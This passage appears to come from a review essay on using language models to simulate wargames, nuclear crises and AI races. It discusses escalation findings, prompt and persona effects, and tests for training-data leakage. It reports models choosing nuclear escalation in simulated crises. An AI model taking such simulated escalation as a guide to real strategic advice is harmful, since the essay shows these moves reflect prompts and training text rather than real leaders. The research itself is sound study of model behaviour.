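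Payne's fullest explanation is about GPT-5.2's restraint. In games without a deadline, the model escalated to battlefield nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it escalated to them every time and won 75% of its games. Payne thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, by rewarding harmless answers, made GPT-5.2 prefer restraint unless defeat is otherwise certain. He admits that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

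The deadline games also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges. In one, the players read that "success requires decisive nuclear action" and that the side that hesitates faces annihilation. In another, they read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason but that "all options must be considered". A player that simply followed its prompt would escalate in these games, whatever it had learned in training.

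The rules also reward escalation in every game. A player that concedes while its rival advances loses territory, so a concession helps only if it makes the rival relent. Threats against cities gain less territory until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which makes the first use more valuable. Players could not see the formulas behind these rules, but they saw each turn's results and could learn from them.

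Some of Payne's support for theories of war also comes from the prompts. According to power transition theory, war becomes likely when a rising state challenges a dominant one, because each side sees an opportunity that may not last. Players in all the games about such a challenge reasoned about a closing window, and Payne counts this as support for the theory. But in one of these games Claude explained that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Its reasoning matched the theory because the designer had written the theory into the scenario.

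Payne anticipates the objection that his players were only matching Cold War patterns. He replies that each model played both sides and kept its own style, and that three models with the same prompts behaved very differently. This is a good argument that the literature alone doesn't determine the moves, though different post-training could produce different styles from the same training text. He also argues that players following the Cold War would have managed the crisis carefully, as the real leaders did, and would not have started a nuclear war within five turns. This is less convincing, because the superpowers' strategists wrote at length about using nuclear weapons against each other, even though it never happened. A model that learned more from Kahn's escalation ladder than from the diplomatic record might well escalate.

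### What strategists and governments publish

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) develops the explanation that Rivera and colleagues had only suggested. Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at Berkeley, point out that language models learn only from the strategic thought that is available as text. The classic books on nuclear strategy explore threats, commitment and resolve. Surveys and wargames about nuclear decisions tend to begin when leaders are already considering nuclear use. Much less has been written about how to stop a nuclear war after the first strikes, or how to accept defeat when the alternative is a general nuclear war.

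Their second argument is that governments' published doctrine overstates their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence works only if an enemy believes the threats. Officials and experts discuss their doubts in private, and those discussions rarely become training text. A model that learned about leaders from public statements would therefore expect them to be more resolute than they are.

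If simulated players only repeat what has been written, this argument predicts the direction of their error. Writing about AI races may be skewed in a similar way. A company that wants investors, or a government that wants to impress a rival, has reasons to sound determined to win, and usually discusses its doubts only in internal meetings. If the writing is skewed this way, players that repeat it would race more readily than real companies and governments do.

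Panda and Reddie call their explanation plausible and acknowledge that inferring what a model learns from its training text is uncertain. They don't count the texts on each side, and training text also includes a great deal about Hiroshima, arms control and the horrors of nuclear war. Tice and colleagues showed that changing the training text can change a model's choices, but their documents were about AIs, not states. The literature alone also can't explain why GPT-5.2 showed restraint in some of Payne's games and not in others, since its training was the same in all of them.

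Panda and Reddie also reverse Payne's idea about post-training. They present it as an explanation of how human feedback makes models escalate, but Payne proposed it mainly to explain why GPT-5.2 held back from escalating.

One proposal is for strategists to write more about restraint and ways of ending wars, partly because future models will be trained on it. If current models escalate because of what strategists have written, those future models would escalate less. But their restraint would be no better evidence about real leaders than current models' escalation is, because both would come from what strategists chose to write about.

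### Players who found a way out

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson of Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describe games that had different outcomes. The players were Red and Blue, two nuclear powers with a long-running border dispute.

In the first version, the players set their own agendas and described their moves freely. They avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again found ways out of the crisis, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were used.

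They conclude that escalation may depend on the objectives a game gives its players and not on a disposition in the models. They are cautious because they ran each version only a few times. Their design also differs from Payne's in at least two ways, since its players had no set goals in the first two versions and no menu in any version. They say they don't know which difference mattered.

The third version helps a little with that question. Its players still had no menu but used nuclear weapons, so a menu is not necessary for nuclear use. The change in objective is the more likely cause of the difference between League and Dawson's own versions, although a few runs could differ by chance. Whether objectives explain the difference from Payne's games is less clear. Payne notes that his code never states an overall goal, and he assumes that the players were pursuing their state's security.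 But his scenarios set strong stakes. In one, whoever holds more territory after 15 turns wins the entire supply of rare minerals and the other side gets nothing.

Rivera and colleagues had already rerun the neutral situation with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.0, removing the nations' objectives but keeping their histories. The average escalation score did not change significantly for any model, and the share of violent and nuclear actions fell significantly only for GPT-3.5. Objectives therefore made less difference in that test than League and Dawson's hypothesis suggests. However, these were much older models, and the nations' histories may have implied their objectives.

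Even if objectives do turn out to matter most, the literature could still be involved, because an objective can affect a language model in two ways. It gives the player something to reason towards, and it can also trigger a narrative prior. In books and news reports, a leader determined to settle a border dispute on his own terms often uses force. A player given the same objective might use force because it worked out that this was the best way to reach its goal, or because that is how the story usually continues. League and Dawson's three versions can't separate these possibilities.

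In a set of games that League and Dawson ran about the Napoleonic wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. This is a much clearer case of repetition than nuclear use in an invented crisis, because a player responding to the state of the game should sometimes have had no reason to invade.

League and Dawson agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by language models are much better evidence about the models than about how people would fight a war. League and Dawson still want to run such games because governments may soon take advice from these models in a real crisis.

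### Settings and wording

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested simple ways to reduce escalation. They used the neutral game from Rivera and colleagues, had one small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, play all the nations, and ran ten games for each change.

The first change was to the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a low temperature, the model nearly always uses the most probable words. The other changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation, including a warning that adversaries may misread military moves. The other two changed what players had to think about privately before they acted, so that they planned either how to balance their objectives against the risk of provoking a rival or how to de-escalate.

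| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Plan to balance objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Plan to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking players to think about de-escalation had the strongest effect, but this is close to telling them to de-escalate. The result is much like that of the doves in Snow Globe. Such a prompt is useful to an official who wants cautious advice, but it does little to explain why the players escalate without it.

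The effect of temperature is more informative. At a lower temperature, the score fell by almost half. If escalation were the pattern the model had learned best, it should have become more common, because the model would have kept closer to its most probable continuation. For this model, the more extreme moves seem to have come from less probable continuations, which are sampled more often at higher temperatures. That is some evidence against the simplest version of the literature explanation, in which escalation is the standard next step in any crisis.

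The summary of research changed the score by less than a point, while scores in the unchanged games ranged from about 1 to 12. Ten games are too few to distinguish such a small difference from chance. The summary also gave cautious advice to military planners, so the result doesn't show what a model learns from many books about coercion.

Elbaum and Panter expected Mistral to be a hard test because they thought a small model with little safety training would escalate faster than the models in the original study. But its average escalation score of 6.37 was below the 9.8 that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4, and an earlier version of the same model had leaned towards negotiation in the Snow Globe games. Mistral therefore looks like a fairly easy test. Their claim that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature is too strong for results from one small model.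 They also found that escalation rose over the 14 days whatever they changed, though by the last day it was about 40% lower with the lowest temperature or the de-escalation plan.

Their results also complicate comparisons between models in the original study. Rivera and colleagues ran Llama-2-Chat at a temperature of 0.5 and the other models at 1.0. Llama had the lowest average score in the neutral situation, and some of its apparent restraint may have come from the lower temperature. But temperature can't explain all the differences between models. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues that ran seven models at a temperature of 0 and still found large differences between them. Those models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom, which fits the idea that naming a country brings its reputation into the game.

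### An experiment that could separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose a first experiment with one fixed model, one scenario and a few hundred games. It would vary whether the game sets the player's objective and whether the player chooses from a menu. Earlier work has covered all four combinations in some form:

| | Menu of moves | Free moves |
|---|---|---|
| The game sets an objective or clear stakes | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games | League and Dawson, third version: nuclear use |
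| Players set their own agenda | Rivera and colleagues, without goals: average escalation about the same as with goals | League and Dawson, first two versions: no war |

We can't compare the four cells directly, because the studies used different models, stories and rules. If objectives explained everything, we would expect much less escalation in the bottom left cell than in the top left, but the bottom left results come from models about two years older than Payne's. A single experiment covering all four cells would keep the models, stories and rules the same. It should also test each model before and after post-training, because that comparison bears on both Payne's explanation and the literature explanation. Developers of models with public weights often release both versions.

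That makes eight versions of the game. With 50 games each, or 400 in total, the margin of error on a rate of 50% would be about 14 percentage points either way. This is precise enough if the real differences are as large as those between Payne's games and League and Dawson's first two versions.

The explanations predict different results:

| Main cause | Where nuclear use should be common |
|---|---|
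| Objectives | Wherever the game sets an objective, with or without a menu |
| Menu | Wherever there is a menu, with or without an objective |
| Published writing | In the model before post-training, even when it sets its own agenda and describes its own moves |
| Lack of restraint from post-training | Much more before post-training than after it |

The last two predictions overlap, because a base model's behaviour comes from its training text, and post-training may then hide it. Causes may also combine. For example, an objective might lead to nuclear use only when the menu of actions lists nuclear strikes next to trade sanctions. Only an experiment that varies the objective and the menu independently could show this.

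Free play also needs an umpire. If a language model were the umpire, as in Snow Globe, the free and menu versions would differ in their umpires as well as their moves. Human raters could instead match each free move to the nearest menu option, without knowing which version of the game it came from. The software could then apply the same rules to every game.

The base model may also fail to play the game at all, as happened with GPT-4-Base. Researchers could put a few examples of well-formed turns in its prompt, but it is likely to copy them, so half should be peaceful and half aggressive. They should also compare its moves with those of a program that picks at random. If the moves look alike, the base model's nuclear strikes are not evidence of anything it learned.

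Even if changing players' objectives had a large effect on escalation, that would not show whether they choose force by reasoning from the rules or by following the usual story about crises. Researchers could test this by keeping the objective the same, changing the game so that escalation no longer gains territory, and making sure the players know it. Players that reason from the rules should then stop escalating, while those that follow the story would continue.

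AI race games should be classified the same way. The Safe/Unsafe race game belongs in the top left cell of the first table because its scoring gives players an objective and they have only two moves. Its results therefore can't show how the same models would run a company that could set its own goals, share its safety research or propose an agreement to slow down.

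## What persona prompts change and what they leave in place

Almost every simulated player has a persona prompt, even if it only names the country the player leads. Researchers also use persona prompts in the hope that players with distinct characters will stop repeating whatever the model would say by default. A persona prompt takes only a few sentences and requires no new training, so people usually try it first.

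### Too little variety and a commentator's voice

Without a persona, a model's answers tend to cluster around a typical answer. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) calls this the "average persona" and points out that a model can match people's average while varying much less. In the Safe/Unsafe race game, too, people's play varied more than the models'. If ten simulated companies all react to a rival's lead in the same way, the game can't show what happens when one of them reacts differently.

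A language model's default voice is also a problem. Its training data includes a great deal of writing by people who comment on governments and very little by people who run them, and post-training then teaches it to sound measured and helpful. When a researcher asks what China would do, the model may answer as a commentator would. A persona prompt should make it answer as a participant instead.

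Personas differ in how much they leave the model to fill in:

| Type | Example | What the model has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a Chinese vice-premier" | The aims, beliefs and habits of such a person |
| Trait | "You are risk-averse" | What a risk-averse person would do in this game |
| Belief | "Rivals gain only at our expense" | The policy that follows from the belief |
| Action rule | "Match the opponent's last move" | Almost nothing |

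A prompt that assigns a role leaves the most behavior for the training text to shape, while an action rule leaves so little that a short computer program could play just as well. Many prompts mix these types. In Snow Globe, "dove" sounds like a trait, but the doves' instruction to avoid war at all costs was close to an action rule.

Personas make players' descriptions of themselves more varied, but it is much less clear whether they make behaviour vary as it does among people. In *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026), models answered personality questionnaires in line with their assigned traits, but their behaviour did not vary with those traits as people's does. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol how reflective its character was did not make it produce the quick, intuitive mistakes that people make. The models also overdid many of the behaviours the researchers were looking for. One possible explanation in the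 paper is that an AI assistant recommends authoritative sources whatever character it is playing.

Adding detail to a persona prompt may not help. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, 2026) found that richer descriptions made simulated people less distinct from one another and often less accurate. *Pay What LLM Wants* (2025) gave models the profiles of 522 real people before an economics experiment and concluded that the models relied on only a small part of each profile. The review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) reports that models given distinct personas often drift back to generic answers, and that stronger attempts to keep them in character can produce caricatures.

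Variety matters most in games where players gain by acting differently from each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested personas built from the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of 50 human participants. The personas made the models behave more like people, but the models still did much worse than people when players earned more by giving different answers. The race game sometimes rewards acting differently too. Under the 90% cap, a company does better by falling behind a reckless rival than by matching it, and simulated companies with varied biographies could still fail to fall back.

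### Experts and simulated experts in a US–China crisis

The best-known test of personas in a crisis game used models that are now old, so its results are mostly of historical interest. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues had 214 people with backgrounds in the military, government, intelligence or academia play a wargame in 48 teams, then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate such teams in the same game.

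The game takes place in 2026, when a US aircraft carrier and its escorts meet many Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. Each team advises the President. In the first move, it recommends when the ships may open fire and how they may use a new AI-enabled weapon. Before the second move, the President uses the weapon and a misfire causes casualties among the Chinese militia. The team then plans a response to a China that wants either to escalate or to keep things as they are. The two moves offer 21 actions in all, and a team can choose several.

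The researchers counted a match when human and simulated teams showed no statistically significant difference in how often they chose an action. GPT-3.5 matched people on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. With 48 human teams, though, the test could miss a gap of more than 15 percentage points. An earlier version of the study by Lamparth and colleagues still circulates. It has 107 experts in 21 teams and only two models, which matched people on 13 and 8 actions.

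The simulated teams differed from the experts in some consistent ways. In the first move, they were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o also used the AI weapon more to pick targets. In the second, all three models chose to expand arms production more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves, and GPT-4o favoured secret operations. Using a different model would therefore have produced a different American strategy.

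Lamparth and colleagues gave the simulated players the same kinds of background details that the experts had reported about themselves. Changing the mix of backgrounds made no significant difference to any action. Describing every member of a team as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" also made no significant difference, in either move or for any model. Each version of the simulation had 80 games, so the test could have missed differences of up to about 15 points in how often teams chose an action, but it would have detected an effect as large as the one that hawks and doves had in Snow Globe.

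The characters of the people on the imagined team did not affect the models' decisions, but other changes to the prompt did. When the briefing included the President's priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at the Chinese boats more often, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalating the crisis. The models also became more aggressive when the researchers had them write out the team's discussion before deciding.

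The most likely explanation is the simulation's design. A single model wrote the whole team's discussion, so the persona described characters in a script rather than the player making the decision. The simulated players made short statements and mostly agreed, even when told to disagree, which the researchers call "farcical harmony". The age of the models is a weaker explanation, since Snow Globe used models from the same period and its players did respond to their instructions. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that giving each player its own model might work better, but it would take much more computing.

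### What newer models did

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, in four simulations that American universities had already run with students. The simulations covered the Middle East, the rivalry over Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Each group of students played one country or organisation and, in each round, picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options.

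In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, with Gemini and Claude the closest. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. A player picking at random from three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, so in the second round the models did about as well as chance. The prompt may explain some of the fall, because it required each model to choose the actions for both rounds in a single answer, whereas the students discussed the first round's results before choosing again. Only one student group made each decision, so we don't know how often two groups would have agreed.

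The models' explanations leaned towards stability and cooperation. Between 34% and 38% were mainly about de-escalation and strategic stability, and the models rarely argued openly in terms of power. Yet all six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first, as the students also tended to do.

The two studies measured agreement in different ways and against different people, so they aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. Solopova and colleagues also gave every model the same persona, an experienced analyst at a big think tank, and had it decide for all the countries. This role is close to the commentator's voice that a persona is meant to replace, so the cooperative tone may partly reflect the prompt. In both studies one model wrote every part, which makes it hard to tell whether current models would still ignore a pacifist or sociopath persona in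 a crisis. The strong effect of the risk personas in the race game suggests that they would not ignore it.

### When the story outweighs the persona

A persona that works in one game may not work in the next. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026), which introduced the term *narrative prior*, tested this by telling one game as three stories. The player investigates a disease outbreak on an island, a fault in a company's computer system, or a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each version has four stages and six locations, and the player can read documents, talk to characters, run tests or move to another location.

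The researchers wrote ten personas based on learning styles, such as a sociable learner who prefers conversation and a conceptual one who looks for the big picture. Three models played each persona in each story, with seven scenarios and three attempts at each, for 1,890 sessions in total.

The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The models talked most in the disease story, read most in the computer story and tested most in the mansion story, as we would expect if they had learned that doctors consult, engineers look things up and detectives examine evidence. Reading more in the computer story was associated with success, but for two of the three models, talking more in the disease story and testing more in the mansion story were associated with failure.

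Personas had large effects within a single story, and in one case success rates ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the persona. But those effects rarely carried over to other stories. A program trained to recognise the ten personas from behaviour in one story identified them correctly in another only 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%.

Personas carried over best between stories when their descriptions matched something the player could do. "Prefers learning through conversation" matches the talk action in every story, while "high-level thinking" matches no particular action. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewriting the sociable persona in abstract language, so that conversation became "dialogic sense-making". The persona's consistency across stories, measured on an index where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.22 to 0.01. For a persona that wanted to examine every resource, it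 fell from 0.86 to 0.37.

These tests used only GPT-4o, and the first persona was not very consistent to begin with. Wang and colleagues also found that the number of action words in a description did not reliably predict how well it carried over. A quick, intuitive persona with no action words was among the most consistent, because skimming and moving on is distinctive behaviour. A description therefore seems to need clear implications for behaviour, and naming an action is the easiest way to provide them.

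Direct orders did not remove the effect of the story. When the researchers told the model to devote at least 60% of its actions to one type, it usually did more of that action, but the share still differed by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. Replacing "read" and "talk" with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA didn't weaken the story's influence, though this test had only seven sessions per story. Neutral labels for the moves are evidently not enough to disguise a game if the rest of the story stays the same.

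The race game seems to show the opposite, since persona prompts changed play there far more than changes of story did. But "very cautious" nearly specifies a move when the only choices are Safe and Unsafe, whereas a learning style gives little guidance on which of a dozen documents to open. The ratio of 5 to 31 also depends on how mild the personas were and how different the stories were. Wang and colleagues deliberately left roles and action rules out of their main experiment, and their games had no rival. Their result is a good reason to doubt that "values stability" means the same thing in a game about chips as in a game about Taiwan, but it doesn't show that the story always matters more than the persona. Running the six risk personas through all eight stories of the race game would test this directly.

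Wang and colleagues advise writing personas in terms of concrete actions. For a race game, that might mean replacing "takes safety seriously" with "delays a release when a safety test fails". But the designer has then decided what the company does when a safety test fails.

### A second circularity

A persona prompt, like training text, can make a test of a race model circular. Suppose an analyst suspects that governments race because each sees a rival's gain as its own loss. She writes this belief into both players' prompts, they race, and she reports that the simulation supports her theory. But the players would have raced whether or not real governments hold that belief, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and more runs don't raise it.

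In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, this belief corresponds to enmity. Nobody has measured enmity for real governments, and whoever writes a belief persona chooses its level.

Belief personas are still useful for working out what follows from a belief. An analyst can give the players different beliefs and see which ones change the outcome. If the players race even when they think both sides could win, hostility is probably not needed to explain the racing in that game. But she can't learn from the game which belief real leaders hold.

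A role persona is less obviously circular, because the designer only names the role and the model fills in what it implies. For a Chinese vice-premier, the model draws mostly on press coverage, official speeches and foreign analysis, and hardly any of its material comes from the meetings where vice-premiers make decisions. The player may then behave as journalists imagine a vice-premier would, and an analyst who has read the same journalists will find it realistic. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) covers 3,604 games about a crisis over Greenland, played by eight models with role prompts. It acknowledges that no people played the same game and that its simulation does not recover real political psychology.

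A wargame at George Mason University shows how hard it is to judge a role. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the November 2025 game, in which fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform with a naval escort anchored near Svalbard, in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights.

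The designers' prompt for Russia gave weights to strategic goals and to institutions such as the defence ministry and the security services, with the greatest weight on Putin's regime. It also subtracted a penalty for escalation, which was the average of the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. If NATO used force, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Each turn, the model had to produce one Russian decision based on these weights and the penalty.

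The attachés found much of the result convincing. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard ships, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil and staged footage that made the inspection look like aggression. This split the NATO players. The result also contained errors, such as special terms for gas exports to Poland, which doesn't buy Russian liquefied gas.

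Four outside experts on Russia reviewed the game afterwards. Their more basic complaint, which the attachés shared, was that the AI was too rational. It never threatened to use nuclear weapons, took a wildly disproportionate step or acted out of wounded pride. Wolfe gives two likely reasons: the escalation penalty encouraged caution, and models trained on a broad range of text tend to produce reasoned, consensus-style answers. The first reason is stronger, since Payne's players were also trained on such text but used nuclear weapons in nearly every game. The role also didn't produce the volatile Putin familiar from the press, so giving a model a role doesn't always make it repeat the stereotype.

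Wolfe recommends adding what was missing, including sensitivity to humiliation, thresholds for escalation over status, and a profile of the leader's attitude to risk. This would probably make the game more useful for training officers. It would also make the AI behave as the experts believe Russia behaves, so the same experts would find it more realistic. If they were wrong about humiliation, neither the game nor their reviews would reveal it. Wolfe acknowledges that the accuracy of such an adversary is inherently hard to validate.

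### Choosing personas by how well they predict people

One way out of this circle is to choose the persona using data on people's behaviour. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) write candidate personas based on a theory of the behaviour, find the mixture that best fits what people did in one game, and check that mixture against people's choices in different games.

They explain the need for the last step with a game in which a person decides how much of $20 to give to a stranger. If people give between $6 and $9, a player told to offer a random amount in that range will fit the data perfectly but be useless when the sum is $5. A player told "you are self-interested but fair" may fit slightly less well, but it has a chance of working in both games. Holding back half of the data from the $20 game would not reveal this difference, because both halves come from the same game.

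Their main example is a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19 and, if that's right, gets 39. Someone who thinks one step further asks for 18, and so on. Economists call this *level-k* reasoning, where k is the number of steps.

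Manning and Horton wrote personas that reason to different depths and had GPT-4o play each one. They then weighted the personas so that the mixture came as close as possible to the human choices, with each weight at least 0 and the weights adding up to 1. If 10% of people asked for 20, 40% for 19 and 50% for 18, and three personas always asked for 20, 19 and 18 respectively, the weights would be 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The real personas are less predictable, so a computer has to search for the best weights.

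The weighted mixture predicted people's choices in variants of the game better than GPT-4o without a persona. Some other sets of personas, based on historical figures or the Myers-Briggs personality types, also fitted one version of the game but failed on others. A simulated player cast as a famous statesman may therefore behave plausibly in one crisis but not in others.

For the hardest test, Manning and Horton generated 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They had built the personas months before these games existed, and almost none of the games could have been in the training text. On average, the mixture of personas gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability as the model without a persona did, 1.38 times as much as a standard equilibrium prediction and 1.48 times as much as an established model of limited reasoning.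 Both economists have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that provides tools for such simulations, and Horton advises Anthropic. But they registered the experiments in advance, and because they drew the games at random, the result covers the whole set.

This removes the circularity, because people's choices in new games could have shown the personas to be wrong. The personas still rely on theory, since level-k reasoning is a published theory that was almost certainly in GPT-4o's training data. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) takes a similar approach, building profiles from records of what people did in earlier experiments and testing them on new participants and new designs. It also cites a large study by Binz and colleagues in which participants' demographic details and questionnaire answers barely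 improved predictions of their individual choices.

The Safe/Unsafe race game would be a good place to try this because people have already played it. Their choices followed the rival's last move rather than their own attitude to risk, so personas that differ in how readily they copy the rival would be better candidates than cautious and bold executives. Researchers could fit a mixture of these personas to the races under one cap on risk, then test it on races under the other caps and on a three-company race that people had also played.

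Success would show that the personas can predict how paid volunteers play a game for a £2 prize. Manning and Horton's method works for new situations where the same behaviour drives people's choices as in the original data. Nobody knows whether that is true of a company's board choosing a release date. To find out, researchers would need records of what boards decided when a rival was close behind.

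## Held-out scenarios, disguised games and tests for leaked text

A persona prompt changes the character a model plays, but not what the model has read. To limit the influence of that reading, a designer can set a game in events that happened after the model's training ended, keep the game unpublished, tell it through another story, or change the rules so that the usual plot no longer works. A developer can also train a model that has never seen the writing on AI races. Each remedy blocks only some of the ways published text can influence a player's moves.

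A *held-out scenario* is a game or situation that can't have appeared in the model's training text. *Leakage* occurs when that text contains the test material or its known result.

### When leakage spoils a test

*Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) sets out when a researcher can trust a model's measured accuracy. Suppose she gives a model descriptions of games and asks it to predict how each one ended. She must first decide which games she wants to draw conclusions about, such as all published games or games nobody has played yet. Then, for each game, she should compare the probability that it was in the training text, given that she picked it, with the probability that it was there at all. If the two are equal, her choice of games carries no information about the training text, and her measured accuracy is a fair estimate. If they differ, the estimate is fair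 only when the differences are unrelated to the model's errors. They are usually related, because a model does better on texts it has read.

For example, suppose a model's training text covered half of all published games, and the model predicts the outcome correctly for 95% of those games and 60% of the rest. Its accuracy across published games is 77.5%. A researcher who tests it on famous games, 90% of which were in the training text, will measure 91.5%. The right figure for how well it predicts new games is 60%.

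Ludwig and colleagues found leakage in ordinary economic data. In a *recall probe*, they took descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in the US Congress between 1973 and 2016, gave GPT-4o the first half of each, and asked it to complete the rest. The model completed 344 descriptions exactly, and still completed 330 when the prompt told it to ignore anything later than the bill. With 10,000 financial headlines from 2019, the same kind of instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73. Telling the player in a race game to disregard what it knows about AI scenarios would probably work no better.

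They also report that GPT-4o predicted whether a bill would pass with 91.2% accuracy for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. But only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been more accurate. The recall probe is much better evidence that the bills were in the model's training data.

A researcher can satisfy the no-leakage condition by testing a model with published weights only on texts written after the weights were published. She can also use documents that were never public, such as a court's case notes or a ministry's unpublished wargame. Drawing a random sample from a known collection works too, even if the model has read some of the collection, but the result then applies only to that collection. For example, testing a model on fifty random games from an archive shows how well it predicts games in that archive, but it may predict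 next year's games much less well. If she uses the whole collection, she can describe the patterns in it but can't generalise to anything else.

Models whose developers keep the weights private, such as GPT and Claude, are harder to test because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, and the developer may go on training them after release. Ludwig and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4o's results on the same prompts shifted from month to month without any announced change. They also cite an estimate that researchers may have leaked 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them through its services. An unpublished race game may therefore stop being held out the first time someone plays it with a private model. Running a model with public weights on one's own computer avoids this.

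Even a perfect held-out design only ensures that measured accuracy isn't inflated. Accuracy can be measured in the Safe/Unsafe race game, because people have played it and the model's predictions can be compared with their choices. A simulated race between the United States and China has no outcome to compare with, so a held-out design doesn't show that the players' moves are realistic.

### Searching for leaked text

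A recall probe can prove that a model was trained on a text but can't rule it out, since a model may learn from a text without being able to recite it.

Another test compares a text's *perplexity* with how well it compresses. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is 1 if the model predicted every word with certainty, and 10 if it was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Low perplexity alone doesn't prove that the model memorized the text, because a passage that repeats the same phrase is easy to predict. Researchers therefore also run the passage through an ordinary compression program, which has no training text to draw on and compresses repetitive text well. If a passage has low perplexity but compresses badly, the model has probably seen it many times in training.

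Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, used this test on abstracts of neuroscience papers, with the Gettysburg Address as a comparison. The address showed signs of memorisation and the abstracts did not. But for the models whose training text the researchers knew, papers in that text scored much like papers outside it. The test therefore can't reliably detect a paper that appears in the training text once or twice, though it can detect a speech that appears on thousands of web pages. Luo and colleagues suspect that models store scientific papers as general patterns rather than as wording. Models may store papers about AI races in the same way.

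The most direct check is to search the training text, which is possible only when the developer publishes it, as the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) wanted to test whether models could fill gaps in the recorded lives of little-known Black Americans, so they needed an archive that the model had not read. They had 20,686 documents, many of them never widely distributed. They searched the whole public training set of OLMo-2 for every sentence in the archive, and counted a document as seen if its sentences produced at least 100 exact matches. This flagged 21% of the documents, even though the archive was chosen partly for its obscurity.

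As a check on the labels, the model was given 500 flagged and 500 unflagged documents to continue. Its continuations of the flagged documents were closer to the originals, with an average similarity of 0.301 against 0.278 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was small but consistent across several statistical tests.

The threshold of 100 matches can miss short texts. A forty-sentence letter that appears once in full in the training text produces only forty matches and counts as unseen. The flagged documents average about 6,700 tokens and the rest about 1,900, as such a bias would produce, though published books are also longer than letters. A search for exact sentences also misses paraphrases and summaries. Sui and colleagues used this laborious search because they did not trust the easier methods, which try to infer from a model's output whether it has seen a text. They cite studies in which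 those methods often did no better than guessing.

The same kind of search could test whether published writing about races is skewed towards escalation, as Panda and Reddie claim of writing about nuclear strategy. Someone could count the documents in OLMo's training text that describe a company or state speeding up when a rival comes close, and those that describe one slowing down. The counts would show how often each response appears in the training text, but not what the model learned from it.

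### Why rewording a test is not enough

A common way to guard against leakage is to reword the test. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this with MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each of 100 questions. One paraphrased the question, and the other described its main subject without naming it. Six models answered all three versions.

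| Version of the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 61.5% |
| Paraphrased | 56.4% |
| Indirect description | 54.5% |

On average, the models lost 5.1 points when the wording changed and 7.0 when the names were removed. If those losses come from memory of the wording, most of the score comes from something else, which could be understanding or knowledge picked up from many different texts. Reddy M and Karmakar call the second possibility distributed memorisation. A student who has read ten differently worded discussions of an exam question will recognise an eleventh. Paraphrasing stops the model from recognising the sentence, but the model can still use what it has learned about the content.

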